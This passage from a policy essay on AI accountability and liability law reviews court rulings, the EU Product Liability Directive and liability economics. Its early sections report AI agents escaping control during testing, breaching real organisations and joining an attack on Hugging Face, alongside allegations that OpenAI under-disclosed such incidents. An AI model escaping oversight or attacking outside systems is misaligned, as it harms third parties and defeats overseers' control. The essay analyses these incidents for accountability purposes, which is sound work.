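The hearing comes close to Kroll's definition of accountability. A named person answered for an organisation, and the overseer was a parliament that can change the law. The consequences were still unsettled. The government had set up a task force and was considering whether the agent's actions broke Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents. OpenAI said it would welcome that requirement.

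### What "misconfigured" leaves out

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had tests go wrong. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

Calling a test "misconfigured" may be accurate, but it doesn't identify who chose the settings or who should have checked that the agents couldn't reach real targets. The company that ran the tests is the obvious party to hold accountable. An overseer would also need to know who approved the settings, what they had checked, and whether anyone had noticed a similar mistake before.

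OpenAI uses the same kind of language in its technical report, where it blames "subtle misconfigurations" and the scale of training for the difficulty of ensuring that agents can solve every task as intended. This resembles the excuse that software always has bugs. If a company knows that some of its tasks will be impossible, it can plan for how agents will behave when they get stuck.

### Incidents that nobody has described

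On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. As IBTimes UK reports, the complaint says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had described only 27 of these incidents publicly. If so, anyone relying on public reports would have missed about two-thirds of the cases the company knew about. (Losing control of an agent doesn't always mean that it attacked someone successfully.)

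Dividing the 80 known incidents by the billions of runs OpenAI's review covers wouldn't give a meaningful failure rate, because many of those agents may have had no opportunity to do anything similar. The review may also have missed incidents. If it detects nine in ten, there would be about 89 in all, and if it detects half, there would be 160. OpenAI could estimate its detection rate by planting records of known incidents among the logs, as the insurer did with its reviewer's files.

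Few outsiders could do such a review, even with access. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review, which involves about 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic told the hearing it hadn't found any incidents involving Australian government websites. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly Anthropic has looked, which outsiders can't check because only Anthropic has the logs.

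In the lawsuit, the court could order OpenAI to hand over more of its records. The complaint also alleges that after a later escape on 20 September, OpenAI's systems detected the problem within minutes but the training run continued for another two hours. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports Bonta's argument that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed test environment. Bonta can make this argument without establishing why any of the 700 agents joined in. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

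## What courts and liability laws require

Courts have ruled on outputs that nobody could explain or foresee, though not all came from deep learning. The law that applied determined what the responsible party had to do. Some laws require the responsible party to explain a decision or keep records, some make it liable only if it was careless, and some make it pay even if it took reasonable care.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

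Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical program that estimated how much each had improved their pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores, but the company that supplied the program kept the calculations secret. In 2017 a federal court ruled in Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge noted that a data-entry mistake or a bug could make a score wrong without the teacher finding out. The company could keep its calculations secret, but the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

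The teachers mainly needed a way to reproduce their scores, since a general account of how the program worked wouldn't have revealed a mistake in one teacher's data. The ruling doesn't help people turned down by private companies, because due process applies only to public bodies.

European law gives people a right to an explanation from private companies too. The leading ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the score it showed her suggested her credit was very good.

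The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The calculation must be explained even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell someone how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

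Our lender could meet that standard without understanding the model's weights. An engineer can rerun the model with changed inputs and tell our applicant that he would have got the loan with either a clean payment record or no recent move. This explanation is safer for the lender than the letter it sent, because the Court asks for the principles the company actually applied, and the letter relied on an attribution that may misstate them. But the judgment does not oblige the lender to reveal that most of the equally good models would have approved him.

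The applicant may still wonder whether the explanation is true. The Austrian court's expert had wanted the agency to disclose other people's scores so that the woman could check hers. The Court of Justice ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. The applicant therefore gets a short explanation that an overseer with more access can check.

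This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A company therefore can't avoid the right simply by buying its scores elsewhere.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will also cover decisions that a person makes using a high-risk system's output. The deployer will have to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not judging claims for burst pipes. Because the EU has postponed the rules for systems on that list, people probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

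### Answering for what software did

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the tribunal called this a remarkable submission, because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

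In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal did not need to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, because the question was whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, and the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. Air Canada also argued that the correct policy was on another page of its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

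The case has limited legal significance. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The claim was also for negligence, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and found very few errors might not have to compensate a customer the chatbot misled.

California has taken a similar position by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else for part of it. Matthias's argument therefore survives in a weaker form, because a developer can still say that no reasonable developer would have expected this kind of harm.

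Criminal law usually requires proof of personal fault, which can leave the person nearest the machine most exposed to prosecution. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber hadn't designed the system to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and the board gave her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers.

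Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez, who was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Elish uses her case as an example of a moral crumple zone. The description seems only partly fair, since watching the road was her job and she could have done it. But a camera in the car had filmed her looking away, whereas convicting a manager would have required evidence of what that manager knew about the risks. Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family.

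### Finding out who was scored

The largest American case about automated decisions may depend more on records than on anyone's understanding of a model. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. He says that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) quotes her concern that companies could otherwise escape liability by saying they had handed the decision to AI.

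She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, the kind that Bathaee expected opaque models to defeat. The remaining claims rely on disparate impact. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, the applicants don't necessarily have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. They are trying to show that the tools produced statistically worse results for protected groups.

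Suppose a tool recommends 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, and under long-standing American guidelines a ratio below 80 per cent is a warning sign. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about three times in a million. These figures can be calculated without interpreting the model's weights. An employer can defend the tool by showing that it selects for something the job requires. That defence, again, concerns the grounds for using the tool.

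But this calculation requires knowing whom the tool scored. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and reject a wider class action that could cover millions of applicants. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday argues nobody has shown its tools assessed most of the applications, and that employers set up the software differently and make their own decisions.

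Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), from a small news site that summarises the court filings, reports Workday's claim that 112 of the employers in question had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. Workday also says the data handed over so far don't include applicants' ages. These are one side's claims. If they are right, the applicants may have little evidence that the software caused their rejections. But it is also a problem for an accountability scheme if people can't find out whether a program has ever scored them.

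Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The company denies that they do and says it rigorously tests its products for bias. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a list of developments in the case, reports a ruling from around the start of June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. A company can therefore cite its testing in public while keeping the data from the people suing it. One argument for the privilege is that companies might test less if their opponents could read every result, but an overseer shouldn't give much credit for tests it can't see.

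The AI Act requires record-keeping before any dispute arises. High-risk systems, including many that select job applicants, must be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years. The EU has postponed these duties, among others.

Six months seems a short time to keep logs. A rejected applicant might not suspect a pattern until she hears about other people's rejections, and by then the log that showed her score may be gone. Longer storage raises a privacy concern, because the logs contain personal data. The lender could keep a sealed copy of each decision for as long as anyone could sue over it.

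### A frozen pipe under Europe's new rules

Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, compare what a victim has to prove under different kinds of liability:

| Basis of liability | What the victim must prove, besides the damage |
|---|---|
| Fault | The defendant caused the damage intentionally or carelessly |
| Defective product | The product was defective, and the defect caused the damage |
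| Strict liability for a risk | The risk for which the defendant is liable caused the damage |

They argue that opacity and unpredictability can make a fault or defect very hard to prove, even for an expert with the defendant's documents, training data and logs. They conclude that lawmakers should consider easing the victim's burden of proof. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, eases that burden in claims over defective products and counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put the rules into national law. Older products stay under a directive from 1985.

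Suppose a woman buys a heating controller that uses a neural network to decide when her house needs heat. While she is away during a hard frost, the heating stays off for 14 hours. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does €12,000 of damage to her floors and furniture. She can claim for that damage, but not for the controller itself or any property she uses exclusively for work.

She has to prove that the controller was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the flood. She doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The court must consider the effect of any ability the controller has to keep learning after the sale, so the manufacturer can't assume it has no responsibility for what the network learned in her house.

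Her first step is to request evidence from the manufacturer. To do this, she needs enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a plumber's report and a record from her phone showing that the heating was off. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the controller's logs, test results and complaints from other customers. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the material in an understandable form, and a file containing ten million weights probably wouldn't meet that requirement.

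The directive then lets the court presume certain things in her favour:

| What she establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The controller was defective |
| The controller broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The controller was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The controller was defective |
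| The controller was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two she has shown to be likely |

The last row matters most for neural networks. Suppose the manufacturer discloses everything and her engineer still can't say why the network left the heating off. She would have a good argument that proof is excessively difficult, because the directive's preamble mentions both machine learning, as an example of technical complexity, and claims that would require someone to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

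She must still show that a defect is likely, and she could do that with figures from other houses. Suppose 20,000 homes have this controller and pipes burst in 60 of them during the frost, compared with one in 2,000 similar homes with ordinary thermostats. At the ordinary rate, pipes would have burst in about ten of the 20,000 homes, so the controller probably caused about 50 of the 60 cases. If the homes are comparable, the chance that it caused hers is roughly 83 per cent.

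European courts were moving this way before the directive. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, described in Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, the Court also allowed national courts to infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

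The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. If it kept the controller's inputs and that version of the weights, it could replay the night of the frost and might find that the network had called for heat but the boiler had failed to respond. A manufacturer that had deleted the logs might argue that it had nothing to disclose, but it would also have deleted the best evidence for its defence. If nobody can establish why the heating stayed off, the owner wins under the presumption, whereas she would lose under the ordinary burden of proof.

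The manufacturer also isn't liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover when the product went on sale, or later while it was still under the manufacturer's control. The test is whether the defect could be discovered, so being unable to explain why a neural network failed doesn't establish the defence. Running the controller through a simulated week of frost would have revealed that it let pipes freeze, even if nobody could trace the mistake through the weights. The defence is stronger for a fault that appears only in a combination of conditions that no known test would have covered. Member states may exclude the defence in some cases.

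The manufacturer can't avoid liability to her through a contract either. It also can't argue that the defect arose after the sale if a software update under its control introduced it. However, the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The volunteer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked in print would therefore have had difficulty using the directive against the software's developers, even if he had suffered a kind of damage it covers.

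### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover a refused loan or a missed business meeting, so our applicant and the executive stranded by Matthias's elevator would each have to bring a different kind of claim.

A planned AI Liability Directive was also meant to help claimants. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims about AI, according to the original proposal for the product directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the plan because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

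The proposal would still have required a claimant to prove fault. If he also showed that the fault had probably influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that the fault caused the output. Suppose our lender never tested its model on people who had recently moved, and a court found this careless. Without the presumption, the applicant would have to prove that better testing would have changed his score. He might never manage that, because nobody knows what model the lender would have built after better testing. The presumption would have required the lender to prove that the missing tests made no difference.

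The proposal would also have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and presume a breach of duty if the defendant refused. Without it, he depends on national rules, which differ from country to country. European data protection rules do let him demand an explanation, and seek compensation if the lender breaks those rules and he suffers damage because of it. But a lender that clearly explains an unreasonable decision has complied with the duty to explain.

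The withdrawal therefore left the weaker protection against the kind of harm that scoring systems mostly cause. Courts have long been wary of claims for purely financial losses because it is hard to know where such claims end. A burst pipe damages one house, while a bad credit score might lead to claims about every job or home that a person thinks he could have had. That is a reason to limit compensation, but it doesn't justify making the causal link impossible to prove.

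### Whether liability keeps useful systems off the market

Critics of strict liability often argue that it deters companies from selling systems that do more good than harm. Suppose a medical model saves 50 patients a year and injures five whom a doctor would have treated correctly. If the manufacturer must compensate the five but earns little from the 50, it may withdraw the model, and more patients will die. Similarly, lawsuits in the 1980s drove several vaccine manufacturers out of the US market, and Congress responded in 1986 with a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault.

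The usual reply is that a manufacturer can include the cost of compensation in its price. In the heating controller example, 50 extra floods at €12,000 each cost €600,000, or €30 for each of the 20,000 controllers. If the controller saves a household €100 a year on heating, and a frost like this comes every winter, customers should be willing to pay an extra €30 a year for it. If the floods cost €150 a year per controller, the controller would do more harm than good, and it would be better for liability to drive it off the market. Without liability, the 50 flooded households would bear the cost of the floods while the other households still saved on heating.

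This works as long as the manufacturer can charge the people who benefit. It works less well for a free medical chatbot, or for a vaccine that also protects people who never buy it. A public fund makes more sense in those cases, but it gives the manufacturer less reason to make the product safer unless the manufacturer pays more into the fund as the number of injuries rises.

The objection also applies less to the Product Liability Directive than to full strict liability, because a victim must still establish a defect, even if a presumption can help. A diagnostic model that misses a few tumours isn't necessarily defective, since patients may not be entitled to expect a perfect one. Under the directive, a product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists. These limits protect useful systems, but a patient whose tumour a good model missed may receive no compensation.
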